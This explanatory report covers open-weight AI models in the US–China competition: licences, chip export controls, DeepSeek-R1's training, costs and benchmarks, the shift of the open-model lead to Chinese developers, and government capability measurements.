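# Open-Weight AI Models in the Competition Between the United States and China

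## What are open-weight models, and why do two governments compete over them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an app or a paid connection to its developer's servers. The leading American laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their best models closed. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released most of the strongest open-weight models since January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention to them. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and officials in both countries now have to decide whether releasing open-weight models helps or harms their country.

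### Weights, training and running a model

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights in a fixed series of steps to predict the text that should come next. Engineers call the plan of those steps the architecture. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as the learned parameters that overlay an architecture to produce an output from an input. Developers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters, and the largest open models now have more than two trillion.

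The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The developer's computers feed the model a passage, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and change the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of repetitions, the weights hold enough of the patterns of language and fact for the model to answer questions. Developers then use worked examples and automatically scored tasks to teach the model to follow instructions, write code or use tools, a stage called post-training. Post-training alone can yield a new product. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that model as the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

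Running a model, called inference, does not change its weights. Each use takes very little computation compared with training, but the largest models still need far more than an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 was released in July 2026 as a 1.56-terabyte download on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open models. The newsletter Interconnected pointed out that anyone with the considerable computing resources required could from then on run the model without dealing with its maker. Many developers reduce the computation needed for inference with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the model. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active when it processes input and 16 billion when it generates output.

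### What a download allows that an API does not

An API (application programming interface) is a paid connection through which software sends requests to a model running on someone else's servers. The customer receives the model's answers but never its weights.

A vice-president of BOE, a Chinese manufacturer of display panels, told the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, that the company had built its own model on top of Chinese open ones, adding its manufacturing expertise and data from its production lines (*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026). BOE now uses the model in design, manufacturing and quality control. It could instead have sent questions about its panels to a provider's model through an API, and some providers would have sold it a limited amount of further training. But the altered model would have stayed on the provider's servers,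 along with any factory data BOE had uploaded, and the provider could have raised the price or withdrawn the model.

AI developers routinely withdraw models. In September 2026 DeepSeek announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro and would send requests for it to V4.1-Flash from 14 September. DeepSeek's API customers who had fitted their software to V4-Pro would get a different model under the old name, while a company with V4-Pro's weights on its own machines could keep using the model indefinitely.

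Open weights also let other companies sell access to a model. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering it on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models. A customer can therefore use a Chinese model through an API without sending anything to a Chinese company. However, the model a developer hosts sometimes differs from the one it releases for download. Alibaba's Qwen team notes on its download page that the hosted Qwen3.8-Max accepts images and has other features that the published weights lack.

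BOE's model is a derivative model, meaning one made by further training or altering a released model. Another is Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, which AI Singapore developed with Alibaba from Qwen for the languages of Southeast Asia. Distillation is a separate technique in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires only the stronger model's answers, so API access can be enough. Companies often distil their own models, as Meta did to make the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer from its larger Muse model (Hugging Face, 2026). The dispute is over distilling another company's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

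### Open weights and open source

Many companies and newspapers call any downloadable model "open source". In ordinary software, the term means that programmers get the source code, which is the form of the program that people write and edit. Weights are closer to a finished program, so the Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open source AI requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers need not release data they cannot lawfully share, but they must describe where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered the data.

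Hardly any prominent model meets this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Developers have reasons to withhold it, since the recipe is a trade secret and a full list of sources could invite copyright claims. However, Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists several groups that publish data and code as well as weights, including the American non-profit Ai2 with its OLMo models. Lambert places the chipmaker Nvidia's Nemotron models in between, because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data.

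An open-source licence does not by itself make a model fully open source. Meta released Muse Glimmer under a standard open-source licence, but Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK, says in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) that the model is not fully open source because Meta released only the weights. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) says that the definition of open-source AI failed to win general support, and that people in the field have moved towards saying "open weight" and measuring the openness of each component separately. With the weights alone, a user can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it.

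### Three kinds of licence

A permissive licence lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the model, and requires little else than that copies keep the copyright notice. The two common ones, MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software. DeepSeek uses MIT for the October 2026 version of V4.1-Flash. Google and Meta now use Apache 2.0 for their open models, as Brand and Lambert (2026) noted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, from their newsletter on open models.

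A non-commercial licence allows research on a model but forbids business use, so a firm cannot build a product on it without the developer's consent. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reports that Alibaba put such a licence on the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 in 2024, then moved to Apache 2.0 for Qwen3 the next year.

Some developers make a model free for users below a certain size or revenue. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets nearly everyone use the model commercially without charge, but a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from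 both conditions. A manufacturer in BOE's position would therefore owe nothing, while a large cloud company that might undercut Moonshot's own API would have to negotiate. Interconnected called the threshold for selling access comically low, because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Z.ai set its threshold for GLM-5.3 at $10 billion, above which a company that sells model access must pass a security review by Z.ai.

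Nothing in the files enforces these terms. A licence restrains a company that the developer could sue, but it does very little to stop a criminal or a hostile state.

### The main developers

Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their largest models, usually some days or weeks after offering the models through an API. Alibaba long held back the weights of its biggest models, but when it launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, it promised to release them the following week (Alibaba, 2026). eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) reported that Alibaba's large and small models have different licence terms. Moonshot promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the next day. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of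 safety evaluation with outside security partners, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

American practice varies more. Meta led open release for years with its Llama models. In April 2026 it kept Muse Spark closed, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break, but it returned to open weights in August. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) judged Beam, from the start-up Reflection, to be the strongest American model under a permissive licence in October.

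| Developer | Country | Release policy in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | Publishes weights under MIT | DeepSeek |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | Smaller Qwen3.8 model under Apache 2.0; largest under a custom licence | eWeek; Brand and Lambert |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | China | API first, weights soon after; Kimi K3 free up to a revenue limit | Moonshot AI; TechNode |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM) | China | Publishes weights; GLM-5.3 has a revenue limit for companies selling access | Brand and Lambert |
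| MiniMax | China | Publishes weights; M3 has a revenue limit and a list of forbidden uses | Brand and Lambert |
| OpenAI (GPT) | US | Main models closed; published the open-weight gpt-oss in August 2025 | Lambert |
| Anthropic (Claude) | US | Closed | Lambert |
| Google (Gemini, Gemma) | US | Gemini closed; open models under Apache 2.0 | Brand and Lambert |
| Meta (Muse) | US | Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0; promised the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 | Hugging Face; Ars Technica |
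| Nvidia (Nemotron) | US | Publishes weights and most of the training data | Brand and Lambert |
| Reflection (Beam) | US | Publishes weights under Apache 2.0 | Brand and Lambert |

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the US government imposed export controls on the most powerful chips for training language models and on the equipment for manufacturing semiconductors. It wanted to limit China's access to computing power, which developers need both to train large models and to serve them to millions of users. The Commerce Department administers the controls and has revised them several times since. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, including Z.ai, that need a licence to obtain American technology. Meinhardt and colleagues link the chip shortage to the Chinese preference for mixture-of-experts designs, which get more out of limited computing power. Chinese companies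 can still rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, a "remote access loophole" discussed in *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026). Customs checks can stop chips at a border but cannot recall a model file that thousands of people have already copied.

### What is at stake

The two governments are competing for market share and the technical standards that come with it, for security, and for control of the most capable systems.

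Developers earn nothing directly from free weights, but a company that builds on them gets used to the developer's tools and may later pay for the developer's services. Cursor, an American maker of programming software, built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the investor Tunguz asked whether the next Cursor would be built on an American model. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to July 2026, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, Guangming Online, 2026). Wide use can also set standards without formal agreement, because toolmakers write first for the models that most of their customers run. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told People's Daily that developers around the world are starting to judge other models against Chinese open ones.

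A government may distrust a rival's model inside its own offices and industries, and it may also fear what criminals or hostile states could do with any capable model that they can run unsupervised. On 17 August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared a link to the launch of GLM-5.3 and warned that open models with hacking skills close to those of the leading models would significantly accelerate cyber threats. OpenAI sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests, from early tests of other open models, that the threat may be smaller than such warnings imply. Beijing also has to decide how to respond to these risks, and policy analysts in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warn that Chinese regulation may change soon as the models grow stronger.

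Control of the most capable systems matters because a lead is worth little if others can soon download an equivalent. On 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open, and Mozilla put the lag between closed and open models at a little over four months. If that lag holds, an American laboratory that keeps its weights private gains only a few months of exclusive use, which Chinese companies give up when they publish theirs. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to obtain approval before sharing frontier models (the most capable of their time) abroad. Open-source technology would receive approval automatically. Brand and Lambert thought the reaction to the proposal was overblown, but they report that many specialists see it as a framework that Beijing could later use to regulate its AI industry.

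## What did DeepSeek-R1 show in January 2025, and what did it not show?

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, made R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3, a model whose weights it had published in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that V3 performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that its final training had cost less than $6 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice. Most investors and politicians did not notice until after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

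### The release and the market fall

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had previewed its own reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but it kept the weights private and showed users only the final answer. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, along with a technical report and six smaller models, and allowed customers to train other models on R1's outputs. It also charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1, according to VentureBeat.

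DeepSeek launched a chatbot app on 10 January, and on 27 January the app overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). The app ran on V3, and DeepSeek's chat service offered R1 as an option called DeepThink. Amodei suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because users could see its reasoning.

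Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman, Nvidia and Trump weigh in on Deepseek's market impact* (2025) put the loss at about $589 billion at its peak, which the Financial Times called a record for a single day on US exchanges. American technology stocks together lost about $1 trillion. Investors feared that if a Chinese company could match the leading laboratories with fewer or weaker chips, demand for Nvidia's best products would shrink.

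President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry but welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*). OpenAI CEO Sam Altman described R1 as impressive and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that R1 proved Trump was right to repeal President Biden's AI safety rules, because China had not imposed similar rules on its own companies. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations.

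### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence of stages that began with an experiment called R1-Zero. The team took V3 before post-training and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic that a computer could mark. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A program checked the final answers or ran the code against test cases, and the training changed the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning, for which DeepSeek used its own method, GRPO. This training used no human examples of how to reason, yet R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. As training went on, its answers grew longer and it checked its own work more often.

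R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, the team collected several thousand examples in which R1-Zero had reached the right answer with readable reasoning. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. Training on these examples made the model better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score to 59.0. A further round of reinforcement learning, with a small reward for keeping to one language, brought the score back up to 74.0.

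The team then used this improved model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, and added about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation. After training on both sets, the model went through a final round of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless replies as well as correct answers. That round raised the AIME score only from 78.1 to 79.8, but it raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges open-ended replies, from 62.1 to 87.6. Most of R1's mathematical ability therefore came from the automatically marked problems, and the later stages mainly made it pleasant to use.

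DeepSeek also trained six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on the same 800,000 examples. The distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 on AIME. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of that size, the model scored 47.0. A developer with a small model could gain more by training it on a strong model's reasoning than by repeating DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and R1's licence allowed anyone to use R1's outputs for this purpose.

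Sacks soon accused DeepSeek of doing the same to OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*). In the expanded version of their paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues say that V3's original training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but deny deliberately adding such material in the last phase of that training. Because o1 hid its reasoning from users, DeepSeek could hardly have copied R1's long chains of steps directly from it. V3 may still have learned something from OpenAI's answers, but the published account is not enough to determine how much.

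### R1's results against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. Because the company had difficulty reaching OpenAI's API from mainland China, it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

| Test | What it measures | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics, % correct | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems, % correct | 96.4 | 97.3 |
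| Codeforces | Programming contests, rating | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software, % resolved | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing, % correct | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, % correct | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, % correct | 47.0 | 30.1 |

The small differences between R1 and o1 in mathematics mean little. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports about two dozen runs of one of the distilled models on AIME 2024, with scores ranging from 56.7 to 80.0. DeepSeek reduced this noise by averaging 64 attempts at each question, and its score of 69.7 for that model is close to the average of those runs. R1 and o1 were level in competition mathematics, but o1 was clearly better at recalling facts and editing code.

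A model can also score well on an old test because the questions, or discussions of them, were in its training data. DeepSeek removed exact matches but acknowledged that it could not catch paraphrases. It therefore tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which was released after R1 was trained. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, compared with 12.0 for o1, so it could solve problems it had not seen in training.

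R1 was less useful outside such problems. It could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek admitted that R1 was not a huge improvement on V3 in software engineering. It was also easy to misuse. When DeepSeek's testers added prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 per cent of the time, against 12.1 per cent for o1. A separate filter cut this to 4.3 per cent for R1, but the downloadable weights do not include the filter.

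### What $5.576 million paid for

The famous cost figure is for V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the GPU-hours used on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is one chip working for one hour. The expanded R1 paper uses the same method for R1, and the version published in Nature in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives the cost in its supplement.

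| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

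Someone who already had V3 could therefore produce R1 for about $300,000 in computing, and both models together cost about $5.9 million. Many accounts in January 2025 did not separate the two models' costs. Meyer, for instance, gave the cost of R1 as nearly $6 million.

DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that its total excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The total also leaves out salaries and any failed runs before the final one. It counts hardware at a rental price, but a company that owns its chips has to buy them in advance and pay for them even when they are idle. R1's total also omits some preparatory experiments that the team ran with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

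Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H800. He estimated their cost at around $1 billion, roughly 180 times the $5.576 million figure for V3. If the reports were right, DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly below that of American laboratories. The V3 figure is plausible as the cost of repeating the final training run once the method is known, but it cannot be used to estimate what a newcomer would need to spend to reach that point.

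Another popular estimate was that DeepSeek had developed R1 for 3 to 5 per cent of the cost of OpenAI's reasoning model. R1's API price was just under 4 per cent of o1's, so the estimate may have come from confusing the price of using a model with the cost of developing it.

### Was China years behind?

R1 disproved this for reasoning models. It appeared about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1 and, on several tests, matched a version of o1 that was five weeks old. Amodei thought V3 was a better guide to how far behind China was overall, and judged it close to American models that were seven to ten months older.

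He also argued that R1 had appeared at an unusually favourable moment, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought large gains. Any company with a good base model could therefore catch up cheaply. He expected this period to end quickly as the leaders spent hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars on the technique. So far it has not ended. DeepSeek's update to R1 in May 2025 came close to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by Mozilla's measure the lag was still only months in September 2026. However, R1 did not show that China had taken the lead, since DeepSeek was following an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work.

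### Had chip controls failed?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to use scarce computing power more efficiently. Amodei took the opposite view. He had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, and his company competes with DeepSeek, but he gave specific details about the chips. The H800 was legal to sell to China under the original rules until the US government banned it in October 2023. DeepSeek had probably received its H800s by then. If so, V3 shows that the original controls had a gap but provides little evidence about the later version. DeepSeek reportedly also held H20 chips, which were still legal, and H100s, which could only have been smuggled. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's computing complied fully with the export rules.

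Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 per cent, and might need another year or two to have their full effect. Almost two years have now passed, and Chinese developers are still within months of the frontier. The controls have not stopped them from building near-frontier models, although renting advanced chips abroad has eased the shortage. It is harder to say whether China would have moved faster without the controls. DeepSeek named access to chips as its biggest bottleneck, so it is hard to believe that the shortage helped the company overall.

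Amodei's main argument for the controls was that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips, too many for smugglers to buy unnoticed. He expected such AI probably in 2026 or 2027. Training a model on 2,048 chips could neither confirm nor refute these predictions.

### Do frontier models need vast budgets?

DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) reported that DeepSeek appeared to have disproved the belief that AI development requires many billions of dollars. Amodei replied that people were comparing one training run with the entire budgets of American companies, and disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold each year, and that V3 was about half as far along the scaling curve as the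 best American models of a year before. It would therefore have been normal for V3 to cost one-eighth as much as those models. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, V3 was about five times cheaper, a smaller drop than the eightfold one the trend would predict.

He also predicted that companies would use any savings to train better models, and would go on spending as much or more. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the related point that when a resource becomes cheaper, people often use more of it in total. Chinese development since then supports both claims. The largest open models now have about three times as many parameters as V3, although their training costs may not have risen in proportion because they use mixture-of-experts designs.

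One idea behind the sell-off was sound. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that investors had begun to think a "fast follower" could capture much of the benefit of AI, so spending ten times as much to be first might not be worthwhile. Trager thought it was unknown whether they were right. R1 made the question more pressing because DeepSeek gave its weights away, so a company satisfied with o1's level of performance could now have it without training a model.

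## How did the lead in open models pass from American to Chinese developers?

When DeepSeek released R1, Meta had been the best-known publisher of open weights for nearly two years. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July, with a licence that let most companies use it commercially. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls the largest version of Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier. It compares that model with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on tests that now look easy, such as word problems and programming exercises that needed only one function.

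Meta came much closer to closed models in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a closed model had first matched Llama 3.1's score on an index of many tests only 71 days earlier.

### From Llama to Qwen

Chinese developers' models overtook Meta's in ability before Meta gave up on Llama. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in seven sizes in September 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 in December. According to *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects at the start of 2026, Chinese open models had led on most tests for over a year. That dates the change to around the end of 2024.

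Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 to try to catch up, but the release went badly. Meta advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. However, it had entered a version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download ranked far lower. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. It also postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. In July Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, and its next major model, Muse Spark, was closed.

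Alibaba released Qwen3 in the same month as Llama 4, in eight sizes from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Over the year Qwen replaced Llama as developers' default model, and by the end of 2025 Chinese models led American ones in total downloads. Llama remained the most downloaded Western family even though Meta had stopped updating it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, came close to the best Chinese open models but did not pass them.

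### The releases of 2026

In 2026 the lead passed between Chinese companies. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in the same week of April. *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked them as the three best open models in the world. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 a month later and published its weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.6, and Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4 for K2.6.

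Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 matter more than R1 did because they can do much of the programming work that businesses pay Anthropic for. They believe nobody did economically valuable work with R1. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1 could not use tools, which most such work requires.

The columnist 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese companies had released only light, fast models since late July, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship after another. People in China began to ask whether the country's models could still compete. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and its weights on 4 November. It was still the strongest open model on 3 December, two days after Amazon released the weights of Ergo, the strongest American one.

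### Why the lead changed hands

Meta's retreat removed the American company that had been most willing to publish its largest models. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026 without open weights, scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI (2026) calculates from many tests. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released twelve days later, scored 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but an American model would probably have led the open field that spring if Meta had published the weights. The retreat cannot explain how Chinese developers first got ahead, because they did so while Meta was still releasing everything.

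Money better explains why the other American laboratories did not step in. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of more than $65 billion in August 2026, and customers would not pay its prices for a model that competitors could also host. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that depend on frontier AI remaining scarce, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* pointed out. Z.ai has far less revenue to protect. It took in $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body. This argument does not apply to Google or Nvidia, which earn most of their money from advertising and chips and could afford to give away a frontier model. Both have released open models, but none took the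 lead.

The number of Chinese laboratories also made the lead hard to win back. During the sixteen months DeepSeek took to get from V3 to V4, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all released strong models. CAISI already saw a growing number of Chinese companies at the frontier of open models when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. An American challenger had to beat whichever Chinese company had released a model most recently. These companies can also slow down together, as they did in the autumn of 2026.

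Frequent releases in many sizes help explain Qwen's popularity. In December 2025, five Qwen3 models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, had more downloads than all the models Interconnects tracked from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. A small model can run on a laptop, and a developer who later needs a bigger one can switch to a larger Qwen model. But small models are not the most capable ones, and Qwen's large models were much less popular than DeepSeek's.

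Licences probably mattered least. Llama's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and its early versions forbade using the model's output to improve other models. R1's MIT licence had neither restriction. Interconnects nevertheless argues that licences were secondary and that people chose Chinese open models mainly because they were the most capable. Chinese models still lead even though several of the largest now have stricter licences than Google's and Meta's open models, which supports this view.

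Some American critics say Chinese laboratories keep up by distilling American models. 佘 cites K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, because Moonshot improved it after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. The example is weak, since Moonshot could have collected outputs earlier. Even if distillation helps Chinese models stay close to the frontier, it does not explain why Chinese companies release their models' weights and American companies mostly do not.

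### CAISI's measurements

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. The measured gap depends heavily on which tests they use.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in April and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own technical report had put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

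CAISI combines its results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and here those odds equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI converts ability into points so that a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 on that task, so it succeeds 10 times out of 11, or about 91 per cent of the time.

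V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same week, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14. The formula therefore predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61 per cent of the time on one that V4 Pro solves once in ten attempts.

The difference between the two models varied a great deal from test to test, but these predictions rely on one number to describe a model's ability at everything.

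| Test | Subject | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5, % | DeepSeek V4 Pro, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 96 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 96 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | Yes | 81 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 71 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 78 | 44 |
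| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | No | 79 | 46 |

V4 Pro did worst on the last three, none of which DeepSeek's report had included. A developer can choose tests that suit its model, and answers to public tests can leak into training data. Because CAISI's duties include advancing American leadership in AI, it might have been suspected of choosing tests that favored American models if it had not settled on its list before seeing any results. Leaked answers cannot explain the whole difference, since V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public.

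In July CAISI reported that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025. This six-month lag is weak evidence that Chinese developers had gained two months since April, because CAISI had changed its tests in between. Its GLM-5.2 report lists no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weak points. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than V4 Pro.

### Why other estimates are lower

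Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, between January and May 2026. In October 2025, it had put the average gap at three months, or 7 points. These figures average several open models, while each of CAISI's figures describes a single Chinese model. The average is also more reliable than Epoch AI's score for any one model, since the range for Kimi K2.6 alone is 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

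The choice of tests affects the measured lag at least as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and found that it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. CAISI's figure for the same model's lag was nearly twice as long. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months in cyber ability.

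| Open model | Weights public | Lag at release | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days | Raschka |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days | Raschka |
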